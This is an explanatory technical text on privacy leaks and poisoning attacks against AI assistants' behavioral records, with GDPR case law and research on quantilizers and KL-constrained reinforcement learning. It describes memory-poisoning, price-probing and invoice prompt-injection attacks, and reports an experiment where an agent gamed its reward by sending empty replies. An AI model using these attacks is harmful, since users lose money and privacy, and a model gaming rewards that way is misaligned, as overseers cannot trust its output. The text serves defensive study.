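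Li and colleagues then tested three defenses. PrivacyChecker checks whether each reply discloses something inappropriate. The Theory-of-Mind defense assesses what the recipient could do with the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares the agent's choice with the choice it would have made without the record, and withholds choices once the differences add up to too much evidence. The table shows how much UMPeek still recovered on average and how well the agent performed on each of four sets of tasks.

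| Defense | F1 | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.664 | 0.273 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.682 | 0.236 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.482 | 0.155 | 0.356 | 0.288 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek recovered about 65% as much against PrivacyChecker as it did with no defense, and about 90% as much against the Theory-of-Mind defense. Both defenses check the content of each reply, but a series of harmless-looking replies can still reveal information about the user. The counterfactual defense leaked least, but the agent did worse with it than with either alternative on two of the four sets of tasks. No setting both stopped the leak and kept the agent's full performance. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because the choices that make the agent useful to the user are often the ones that reveal something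 about them.

### What a merchant can learn from a pause

Li and colleagues studied what agents choose, but an agent that follows the proposal also reveals something about the person when it stops to ask. For example, a household's grocery orders might average €58, and its assistant might ask about any order above €82.

Suppose a shop can quote a different price each time for the same basket. At €120, €100, €90 and €85, the order arrives hours later or not at all, but at €80 the assistant orders at once. After these five quotes, the shop knows that the limit is between €80 and €85, and it can charge €80 without the assistant asking the customer. The customer might notice the odd prices, but is less likely to if the assistant does all the shopping.

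Acting without asking can reveal just as much. If an assistant's baseline covers what a person buys but not whom they pay, the assistant may immediately order nicotine patches from a pharmacy the person has never used. The pharmacy can then guess that the person has been buying patches elsewhere.

The assistant could hide its pauses by sending all its orders in the evening, whether or not it had to ask about them. This adds no questions, but it delays every purchase, doesn't conceal refusals, and doesn't work for urgent needs, such as a boiler that fails in January. The counterfactual defense would remove the pause itself, since the assistant wouldn't have paused without the record, but this would remove the safeguard as well as the leak.

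### What European data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits each stage. Its *purpose limitation* rule requires a company to collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible one. A supermarket that keeps orders to handle returns can't simply pass them to an assistant's maker, although customers can request their own data and give it to the maker themselves. The maker would then have trouble justifying the use of a spending baseline to price someone's insurance.

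*Data minimisation* limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, and a related rule limits how long it may keep the data. A French case about Amazon's warehouses applied these rules to records of behavior. According to *Employee monitoring*, published by the EU's board of data protection authorities (the EDPB), each worker there has a scanner that records certain tasks in real time. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million, partly for monitoring staff too closely.

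Two years later, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* describes the three measurements in dispute. One flagged items that a worker had scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, another a scanner idle for more than ten minutes, and the third covered the time just before and after breaks. The court found all three lawful because they served the company's legitimate interests without intruding too far on the workers. But as ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) explains, Amazon broke the rule on data minimisation by keeping all its indicators for 31 days, for various purposes, without distinguishing between them.

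Amazon lost on this point because it couldn't show why it needed every indicator for 31 days, so the ruling doesn't make 31 days a general maximum. An assistant's maker has a good reason to keep a record of an annual insurance payment for 13 months, but would struggle to justify keeping every email that long. A full baseline of each worker's behavior would be more intrusive than the simple activity measures in this case, but people can decline a household assistant more easily than they can refuse their employer's scanner.

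Article 22 of the GDPR limits how a behavioral record can be used. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling someone's health insurance could have such an effect, but ordering groceries does not. The exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, though in those two cases the person can still demand human review. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer that disciplined staff whenever their behavior scored as abnormal might therefore be subject to Article 22 even if a manager signed the disciplinary letters.

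These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to cut companies' compliance costs, partly by amending the GDPR (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and still have to negotiate the final text. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights (reported in Turki, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org, 2026).

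### People who appear in someone else's record

The person who installs an assistant can agree to its record-keeping, but the record also includes people who haven't agreed. The household's emails contain the accountant's words as well as the principal's. Monthly payments to a child's therapist reveal that the child is in therapy. If a couple share a bank account, the assistant builds its baseline from both partners' purchases, even if only one of them signed up.

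Routine-looking details can reveal sensitive facts about a person. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner can indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation, which the GDPR specially protects. A record of whom someone writes to and pays contains many similar clues.

The GDPR doesn't cover what a person does with data for purely personal or household purposes, so it rarely gives a correspondent a claim against a friend who keeps old emails. A company that processes those emails for the friend isn't exempt. But the correspondent may not know the company has them, and would then have little reason to ask for a copy or object.

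An agent's choices can also expose other people in the principal's record. If the agent books only restaurants with a nut-free menu when the principal's daughter is coming, a restaurant that handles several of the bookings could work out that she has the allergy.

A maker can reduce how much the record reveals by replacing each payee's name with a code that only the person's device can produce. The assistant can then recognize a payee without storing a readable list. But if a plumber renames the business, the code changes too, and the assistant asks about a payee the person has already paid.

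### What protecting the record costs

Processing the record on the person's own device barely reduces accuracy if the baseline uses only that person's data. A phone can easily calculate averages and z-scores. But the assistant can't compare the person with other people. In Ant International's fraud tests, removing the links between users cut the fraud found among the riskiest payments by almost half. If the language model runs on the maker's servers, the device must also send them the parts of the record that each task requires. Local storage also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's behavior, because UMPeek never needed access to the stored data.

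Keeping behavioral records for only a short time makes little difference for frequent tasks. In Sanders and Yue's tests on cloud permissions, seven days of usage records worked almost as well as 30. But a short record misses rare events such as the annual tax return.

For a simple baseline, the assistant can avoid most of that exposure by storing totals instead of individual purchases. It needs only the number of orders n, the sum of their amounts Σx, and the sum of the squared amounts Σx². The mean μ is Σx/n, and the variance is Σx²/n − μ². The assistant can then delete every order and still compute exactly the same z-scores. But it can no longer show the principal a past purchase as evidence, or recalculate the baseline using a feature it didn't track.

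Summarizing text involves a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing an agent's history to key facts cut the word-for-word recovery of planted secrets by 64% to 76% and kept nearly all the information useful for personalization. Their own results show that an outsider can still recover much of the meaning.

Coarse categories reduce accuracy when an action is harmful because of a detail they leave out. The Unix command records had the same weakness. If a household record contained only "plumber, €500 to €1,000", the forged invoice for the boiler repair would look ordinary because the changed bank details would be missing.

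Differential privacy takes a more mathematical approach. It adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one item was in the data. A method M has this property with privacy level ε if, for any two records D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, adding or changing one item can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Without the noise, someone who saw the household's total grocery spending rise from €3,016 to €3,076 could conclude that the latest order was €60.

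The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference one item could make. If the assistant caps each order at €200, changing one of 52 orders can move the average by at most €200/52, or about €3.85. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, whose standard deviation is √2 times that difference divided by ε.

| Figure released with ε = 1 | Item hidden | Largest effect of one item | Standard deviation of the noise |
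|---|---|---|---|
| Average of one household's last 52 orders | One order | €3.85 | €5.40 |
| Average of one household's last eight orders | One order | €25 | €35 |
| Average across 10,000 households | One household | €0.02 | €0.03 |

The household's limit is €24 above its average. An error of about €5 is tolerable, but an error of €35 makes the limit meaningless. Short retention therefore makes differential privacy less accurate, because a shorter record needs more noise. Averages over thousands of households need hardly any noise, so the method is much better suited to data that a maker pools from its users.

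Differential privacy makes it particularly hard to recognize new payees. Whether someone has ever paid a certain plumber may depend on a single payment, which the noise has to hide. At ε = 1, an assistant that was equally reliable for new payees and for those paid once could be right at most 73% of the time, so it would treat about one new payee in four as familiar. Calculations that never leave the person's device don't need noise, as long as outsiders can't observe the resulting decisions.

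An assistant doesn't need a behavioral record to follow limits that the person states outright. It can follow a limit of €80 a week for groceries from the first day. But it has to ask more questions, because people can't foresee everything and, like Yan's participants, often choose "ask" when they could set a firm rule.

A stated limit can also help a merchant charge more. If a shop can read a signed mandate for running shoes at up to €120, it has little reason to offer them for €105. The bank could check the mandate instead and tell the shop only whether the payment is approved. The shop could still try different prices to find the limit, but it would learn the limit the person had chosen, not what they usually spend.

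## Attackers who shift the baseline slowly

A shop that has found the highest price an assistant will pay without asking can also try to raise that limit. If the shop charges slightly more each week and the assistant adds every order to its baseline, the limit rises too. This is baseline poisoning, in which someone manipulates the record to make harmful actions look normal. The shop doesn't have to break into the record, because the assistant adds the orders itself.

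### How fast an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much false data an attacker needs to shift a baseline. Their detector accepts a new data point, such as the price of an order, if it lies within a distance r of the average of past data. Only accepted points update the average, so one enormous order would not move it. The attacker knows the average and r, and can add data but not change or delete any.

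In the household example, grocery orders average €58 and the assistant asks about any order above €82, so r is €24. For an attacker to get a €202 order through without a question, the average has to rise by D = €120, or 5r. The attacker always does best by placing an order exactly r above the current average, since that is the largest the detector accepts.

If the detector keeps all n past points, each new point counts for a little less than the one before. The first attack point is one of n + 1 and moves the average by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the total shift is

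D = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives i ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1), so the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance.

A detector that forgets old data can instead give each new point a fixed weight of 1/n. Every attack point then moves the average by r/n, and the attacker needs only i = nD/r points. With n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

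| Shift in the average | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if each new point has weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2r | 221 | 200 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5r | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data lets a baseline follow honest changes in habit, but it also lets an attacker make a large shift with about 29 times less effort. Kloft and Laskov still don't recommend keeping everything, because a detector that did so could hardly adjust to change. They found that the attacker's progress was roughly linear whether the detector dropped the oldest point, a random one, or the one most similar to the new point. Even a detector that keeps every point does little to stop an attacker who wants only a small shift.

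These figures assume that r never changes. Kloft and Laskov kept it fixed partly because a detector that learned r from the data would give attackers a second thing to poison. The household's baseline has this weakness, because it sets its limit at 3 standard deviations above the average and recalculates both. If each order has a weight of 1/52 and r stays at €24, an attacker needs 260 orders, or five years of weekly shopping, to raise the limit to €202. If the assistant also updates the standard deviation with the same weight, each order at the limit widens the range for the next one, so the attacker needs only 23.

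### When the attacker supplies only some of the data

Most attackers can't supply all the data, and honest data pull the average back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, and the honest points still average what they did before the attack. Each new point moves the average forward by νr/n on average because of the attacker, and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of everyone else. The two effects cancel when

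D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 10% of the household's orders could raise the €82 limit by only about €2.70. To raise it to €202, the attacker would need to control five of every six orders.

One shop accounts for a small part of a household's total spending, but it sets every price in a baseline that covers only orders from that shop, so ν is 1 and the bound disappears. Sorting an assistant's actions into narrow categories makes ordinary mistakes easier to spot but gives each supplier more control over the baseline for its own bills.

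The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. As the average moves, some of them fall outside r, and the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false alarm rate rises above a set level α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. The bound on the expected shift then becomes

D ≤ r × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

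With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.117r, hardly more than the 0.111r that the simpler formula gives.

A busy website can quickly measure a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data until the estimate of this rate is reliable, for example for 24 hours. A household that orders groceries once a week would need years to measure it, since one needless question in 52 orders is already a rate of almost 2%.

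The formulas were tested on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute, using 20 real methods of attacking web servers. When the attacker supplied all the new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of the 250 training points was enough to get an attack accepted. When honest traffic continued, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to supply 5.5% of the traffic for the easiest attack and 15.2% for the most demanding. In simulation, the attacker failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6% on the easiest attack, and failed with 14% and succeeded with 16% on the most demanding.

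The shares are this low because the attacks already looked almost normal, lying only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary. Although generating 15% of a popular website's traffic would be expensive, sending 15% of one person's invoices or emails would not be.

### Slow poisoning of networks and machines

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a more complicated detector, which learns the main patterns in a computer network's traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit them. They used traffic data from Abilene, a network that linked American universities. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network first sends irregular junk traffic along the same route, so that the detector learns to expect large swings there.

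On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. A week of junk that increased traffic on the route by 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. In a gradual version of the attack, called Boiling Frog, the attacker adds more junk each week. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. The gradual approach needs far less junk and only moderately more time, according to the 2009 paper *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*.

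Learning more patterns didn't protect the detector. In *Antidote* (2009), the same group built a version using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. Poisoning affected this version much less, and it raised fewer false alarms under attack than the original.

The median is an example of a robust statistic. If a shop inflates 12 of the household's last 52 orders from €58 to €200, the average rises to about €91, but the median stays near €58. Once the shop has inflated more than half of the orders, the median moves too. Robust statistics therefore depend on most of the data being honest, so they don't help with a supplier who sends every bill and can inflate most of them.

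Attackers can also poison detectors that throw out suspicious data before learning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes an attacker who controls a sensor in an industrial plant. The attacker might make the sensor report that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. The plant regularly retrains its detector, using only readings that raised no alert. This forces the attacker to change the readings in small steps, but the attack still worked on artificial and real plant data.

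The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. An earlier paper by two of them, Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), suggests that detectors for physical systems resist poisoning better than those in other fields. One likely reason is that a plant's sensors measure related things, so a false reading from one must agree with the others to go unnoticed. A household has fewer cross-checks, though an assistant could compare a grocery bill with the prices at another shop.

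Attackers can poison a system even with correctly labeled data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied software that looks for programs unlike those a malware classifier has seen before. People check these programs, label them correctly, and use them to retrain the system. The attacker adds the same distinctive feature to many harmless programs, so the retrained system associates that feature with harmless software and may let through malware that has it.

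Against the classifier alone, 100 such programs let 87% to 100% of the malware through in one set of tests. Fooling the classifier and the drift detector together was harder. With some detectors, adding more poisoned programs made the attack less successful, because the detector learned to tell programs with the feature apart from ordinary harmless ones. This attack takes effect at a single retraining instead of building up slowly, but it still matters for an assistant because a genuine, wanted and correctly labeled purchase can add something to the baseline that an attacker can use.

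### Building a good record in order to abuse it

Bust-out fraud exploits an accurate credit record. A fraudster opens a credit card account, often under a false identity, spends modestly and pays every bill on time. The lender concludes that the customer is reliable and raises the credit limit. The fraudster then spends everything available within a few days and disappears. Before disappearing, some pay off the balance with a payment that later fails, so they can use the credit again before the lender notices.

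Suppose the credit limit starts at €1,000 and reaches €10,000 after 18 months. Preparing the fraud has cost the customer little, because they wanted the things they bought in the meantime. Checking the record for false entries won't protect the lender, because there are none. A spending baseline would probably flag the final burst of purchases, but asking the customer to confirm them wouldn't help, because the customer is the fraudster.

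The lender's mistake is to trust a borrower with large amounts because they handled small ones well. An assistant could make the same mistake if it stopped asking about a supplier's invoices after its principal had approved 12 of them. A dishonest supplier could send 12 correct €40 invoices and then a €400 invoice for work that nobody did. Twelve payments of €40 are reasonable evidence that another €40 invoice is correct, but not that a €400 one is. Trust scores based on an agent's last 50 actions have a similar weakness, since an agent can take 50 harmless actions before a harmful one.

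An assistant can at least ask its principal about the false invoice. Unlike the credit card customer, the principal has no reason to approve it and may know that nobody did the work.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Many AI agents keep notes about the user's preferences, contacts and earlier tasks in a memory that they consult in later sessions. Researchers have shown in experiments that outsiders can plant false notes in this memory through material the agent handles in its ordinary work. Those notes can then influence what the agent does later, even when the user's request is harmless.

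A false note can do much more than a false payment record. With 1,000 past points, shifting an average by 5r takes at least 5,000 new ones, because each can move the average only slightly. A language model has no fixed limit on how much one note can influence it. A single sentence claiming that the user always approves invoices from a certain company might immediately change the model's behavior as much as years of payments would.

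An assistant should therefore calculate its baseline from the bank's transaction list and the user's sent mail, not from its own notes about the user's habits. If it relies on a note, it should be able to show the user the original message or payment behind it. This would also expose accidental errors, such as when the assistant recorded a single purchase as a habit.

### Which defenses work

**Learning only from confirmed actions** keeps out anything the principal would refuse. People let through 40% of a simulated assistant's overreach. If they let through poisoned records at the same rate and confirmed all the honest ones, the maximum expected shift in the average would be 40% of what it would be without confirmation. For an attacker who supplied a fifth of the data, that maximum would fall from 0.25r to 0.1r.

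In practice, people would probably let through more, since the attacker designs each record to look ordinary. Confirmation also does little against a supplier who sends every bill, because every bill that gets through still comes from that supplier. It slows the shift but doesn't limit how far it can go. Asking about every routine action would defeat the purpose of the baseline. A monthly review of the record would interrupt people less, but the assistant would have to wait until after each review to learn from new entries.

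**Marking where each record came from** stops outsiders from passing off their own claims as the principal's behavior. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to single actions. In its example, the user wants an invoice paid to account B, but a line in the invoice tells the agent to pay account C. The agent can take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can name the recipient. The system labels input from the user or the agent's operator separately from what the agent reads while working, then chooses between the proposed action and an alternative. In tests on four kinds of security problem, no competing defense did better at both stopping attacks and getting the user's work done.

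The system doesn't protect a long-term record, but its labels could help. Yan and colleagues treat anything the agent writes after reading outside material as coming from outside too. Under that rule, a note the agent wrote after reading a web page could never count as evidence of what its user wants. The labels wouldn't expose a shop that slowly raises its prices, because the user really did order the groceries.

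Comparing new behavior with an old, fixed copy of the baseline is the best way to notice a slow shift. Suppose the shop raises the household's order by €1 a week. An assistant using a 52-week sliding window would never ask about the increase, because the average also rises and each new order stays less than 2 standard deviations above it. After a year, the order would cost €110. If the assistant instead uses the earlier running-total method for detecting changes in habit, with the original €58 average as its fixed reference, it asks in the twelfth week, when the order costs €70.

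The comparison shows that spending has changed but not why. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) write in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing drift detectors can't tell real change from change an attacker has faked, and they propose a detector meant to resist false data. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that watching for drift can reveal poisoning but makes the anomaly detector less accurate.

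A household assistant can ask its principal whether a price rise is right. If the principal approves it without checking, the attacker can start again from the higher price. The old copy of the baseline must also be free of manipulation, so the assistant should build it from records that predate its own purchases, if possible.

**Capping the rate of change** slows an attacker down. If the household's €82 limit can rise by at most 2% a month, it reaches about €104 after a year and €269 after five. The cap also delays legitimate changes. When the new baby raises the weekly order to €95, the limit takes eight months to catch up, and the assistant asks about the groceries every week until then. An exception for increases that the principal explicitly approves would solve this, but it would again depend on the principal's attention.

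**Absolute limits that no history can raise** work even if nobody notices the attack. If the household sets a maximum of €150 per grocery order and €500 a month, a shop can shift the baseline for years and the agent still won't pay it more than that without asking. The monthly limit keeps the shop from getting around the order limit by splitting a large bill into small ones. European banks already follow a similar rule. They can't apply the exemption based on a customer's normal behavior to payments above €500. A false note in the agent's memory can't change the limit as long as the bank enforces it and the agent can't edit it.

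Such limits are crude because people have to set them above their normal spending, and an attacker can take the difference. In this example, the shop could charge €125 instead of €58 for each weekly order and stay within both limits in a four-week month. An absolute limit therefore works best alongside an old copy of the baseline, because comparing orders with that copy would reveal the increase long before they reached €125.

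For actions without a price, the equivalent is a rule such as "always ask before sending anyone my bank statements." With that rule, the assistant would ask before emailing them to the accountant's hijacked mailbox. But the person would probably say yes, because they have sent the statements every month for a year.

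## Reinforcement learning held close to a model of a trusted person

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. Some researchers have tried to make such systems safer by keeping their behavior close to what a trusted person might do. Under strong assumptions, this gives mathematical guarantees about how much harm an agent can cause while pursuing its goal.

Reinforcement learning needs this constraint because a reward rarely captures everything its designer wants. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a video pinball player that trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to score indefinitely. Similarly, a household assistant rewarded for the balance left in the bank account each month could earn a high reward by not paying the bills.

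### Picking from the person's better options

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It uses D(a), the probability that a trusted person would take action a, and ranks the possible actions by how well they serve the goal. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the person might do.

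To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides them by q. Its probability Q(a) of taking any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. If each action has a cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The right-hand side is the person's expected cost multiplied by 1/q. If the person's choices cost €2 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most €20.

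Suppose one in 1,000 of the person's choices causes a €2,000 loss and the rest cause none. If the harmful choice scores best, an ordinary optimizer picks it every time and loses €2,000. The quantilizer picks it one time in 100, for an expected loss of €20. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, says in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit losses in this way.

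The guarantee is only relative to the person's own conduct. If the person would certainly send the bank statements to the accountant's hijacked mailbox, the quantilizer may send them too.

The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of the person's choices lose €100 and half bring a benefit of €96 that the reward doesn't measure. The average cost is €2, but the best-scoring tenth might contain only losses, and the quantilizer would then lose €100. Carey proves that quantilizing gives no guarantee when unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited.

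Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. They beat reward-maximizing agents in all three, but an agent that only imitated the human players did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from 380 recorded games and could only approximate the players' behavior.

A similar method gave modest gains in a robot test. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a method that generates 75 candidate actions and chooses among several high-scoring ones, in case the top score is a mistake. Several settings raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% by 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice too widely lost most of the gain.

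### Harm that takes several choices

The factor of 1/q applies to one choice. Suppose an assistant can save money by turning down the heating, skipping the boiler service and cancelling the home insurance. The person would do each with probability 1%, independently of the others. If all three happen in one winter, a burst pipe costs the household €20,000.

The person would do all three one time in a million, for an expected cost of €0.02. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes each choice separately may do each 10% of the time, and all three one time in 1,000. Its expected cost is then €20, or 1,000 times the person's. With n such choices, the expected cost can reach (1/q)^n times the person's.

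The assistant could instead choose once among complete plans for the winter, which brings the factor back to 10. But its choice then has to come from the best tenth of winters the person might have, which limits how much it can improve on the person. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute them. It assumes independent costs, so it doesn't obviously cover harm that comes only from a combination of decisions.

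The proof also uses the person's true probabilities, while a real assistant has only an estimate. If the person would take a harmful action one time in a million but the model estimates one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it one time in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as the person would. Even without an attacker, any model that assigns some probability to actions missing from the record can overestimate in this way.

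### Paying for distance from the person

Developers of language models more often use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities π(a) are from the person's:

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/D(a))

If the agent always does something that the person would do one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the agent ever does something the person would never do, the divergence is infinite. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

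An agent that maximizes its score u minus λ times its divergence from D, a model of the person's behavior, takes each action a with a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(u(a)/λ). *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses this rule for planning, with an estimate of past behavior as D. Suppose an unusual action scores 5 points more than the usual one, but the person would choose it only 0.1% of the time. The agent chooses it 13% of the time with λ = 1, and 96% of the time with λ = 0.5. The penalty therefore makes unusual actions less likely, but a large enough score advantage can outweigh it.

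In language models, D usually comes from a base model trained to predict text written by a vast number of people. Staying close to D keeps an assistant close to what people in general write rather than to what its own principal does.

### Why a learned prediction leaves gaps

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can fail when it is measured against a learned prediction of a trusted person. Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the person would never share a password, but the model M gives it a probability of 0.5%. M still predicts the person very well, with KL(person‖M) at only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies M exactly incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

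A sensible predictor has to leave such gaps, because it can't know what someone will do in a situation it has never seen. Their main theorem shows how large the gaps can be. It assumes that:

- trusted people took all the actions in an initial record
- the predictor considers every computable explanation of those actions, and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit in its program (an idealized method called Solomonoff induction)
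- an event E then happens for the first time

For any target v below the best achievable score, some policy π then beats v while staying within this distance of the predictor for the rest of its life:

KL(π‖M) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × M(h)) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the goal, M(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The limit is low when the goal and the event are simple to describe.

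The proof takes each program that predicts the person and adds the instruction "after E, do whatever scores highest." Until E happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered programs keep at least about a millionth of the originals' weight. After E, an agent can adopt the altered behavior while diverging from the model by at most 20 bits in total, however long the behavior continues.

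The household's first boiler failure could be such an event. The record doesn't rule out that the person pays bills normally until the boiler fails and then stops paying altogether. A predictor open to every possibility gives even this silly explanation some weight, and an agent rewarded for a high balance has a reason to look for it.

More data helps surprisingly little. Simple events gradually stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

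The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists close to the predictor, but training may not find it. Whether the policy is harmful depends on the reward. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the result's relevance to real systems depends on whether their predictions in new situations resemble those of Solomonoff induction.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for this in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a second model rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's lines sounded. Mixtral was also the base model that the agent had to stay close to.

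A fixed penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) worked badly, because once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers instead gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

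The agents learned to send empty replies. This tended to make the student send empty replies too, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The first few used much of the budget, but later ones used very little of it, because a model that has just seen several blank lines assigns a high probability to another. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation.

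GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the base model would do about one time in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the model but exceeded it relative to how real people behave.

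When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, silence was about as common as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

The experiment used one artificial task and an old model, and a quirk in the reward gave silence a high score. It supports the claim that an agent can switch a predictor into a simple, unlikely pattern while incurring only a small penalty. It didn't test whether high-scoring behavior is generally simple, which the theorem also relies on.

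### Asking when models of the person disagree

The proposed remedy replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) that keeps several plausible models of the person. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability.

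Suppose an invoice for an ordinary amount arrives from a plumber the household has never used. In model A, the person cares mainly about the amount. In model B, they are wary of any new payee.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Phone the plumber first | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Ask the person | | | 70% |

If model B instead gave 85% and 15%, the imitator would ask only 5% of the time. With a single baseline, the designer has to decide in advance whether a familiar amount makes up for an unfamiliar payee, but here the imitator asks because it is uncertain.

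As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a limit on an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. For example, if the person would never share a password, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and an agent under any finite limit can't share one either.

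Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. The agent makes four yes-or-no choices for each restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked the agent 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

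The theory guarantees much less. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so questions become rarer but may never stop. With this example's settings, the limit is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to help predict how many questions to expect.

Answering the imitator also takes more effort than answering a permission prompt, because the person has to choose the action rather than just approve one. But this should make careless approval less of a problem.

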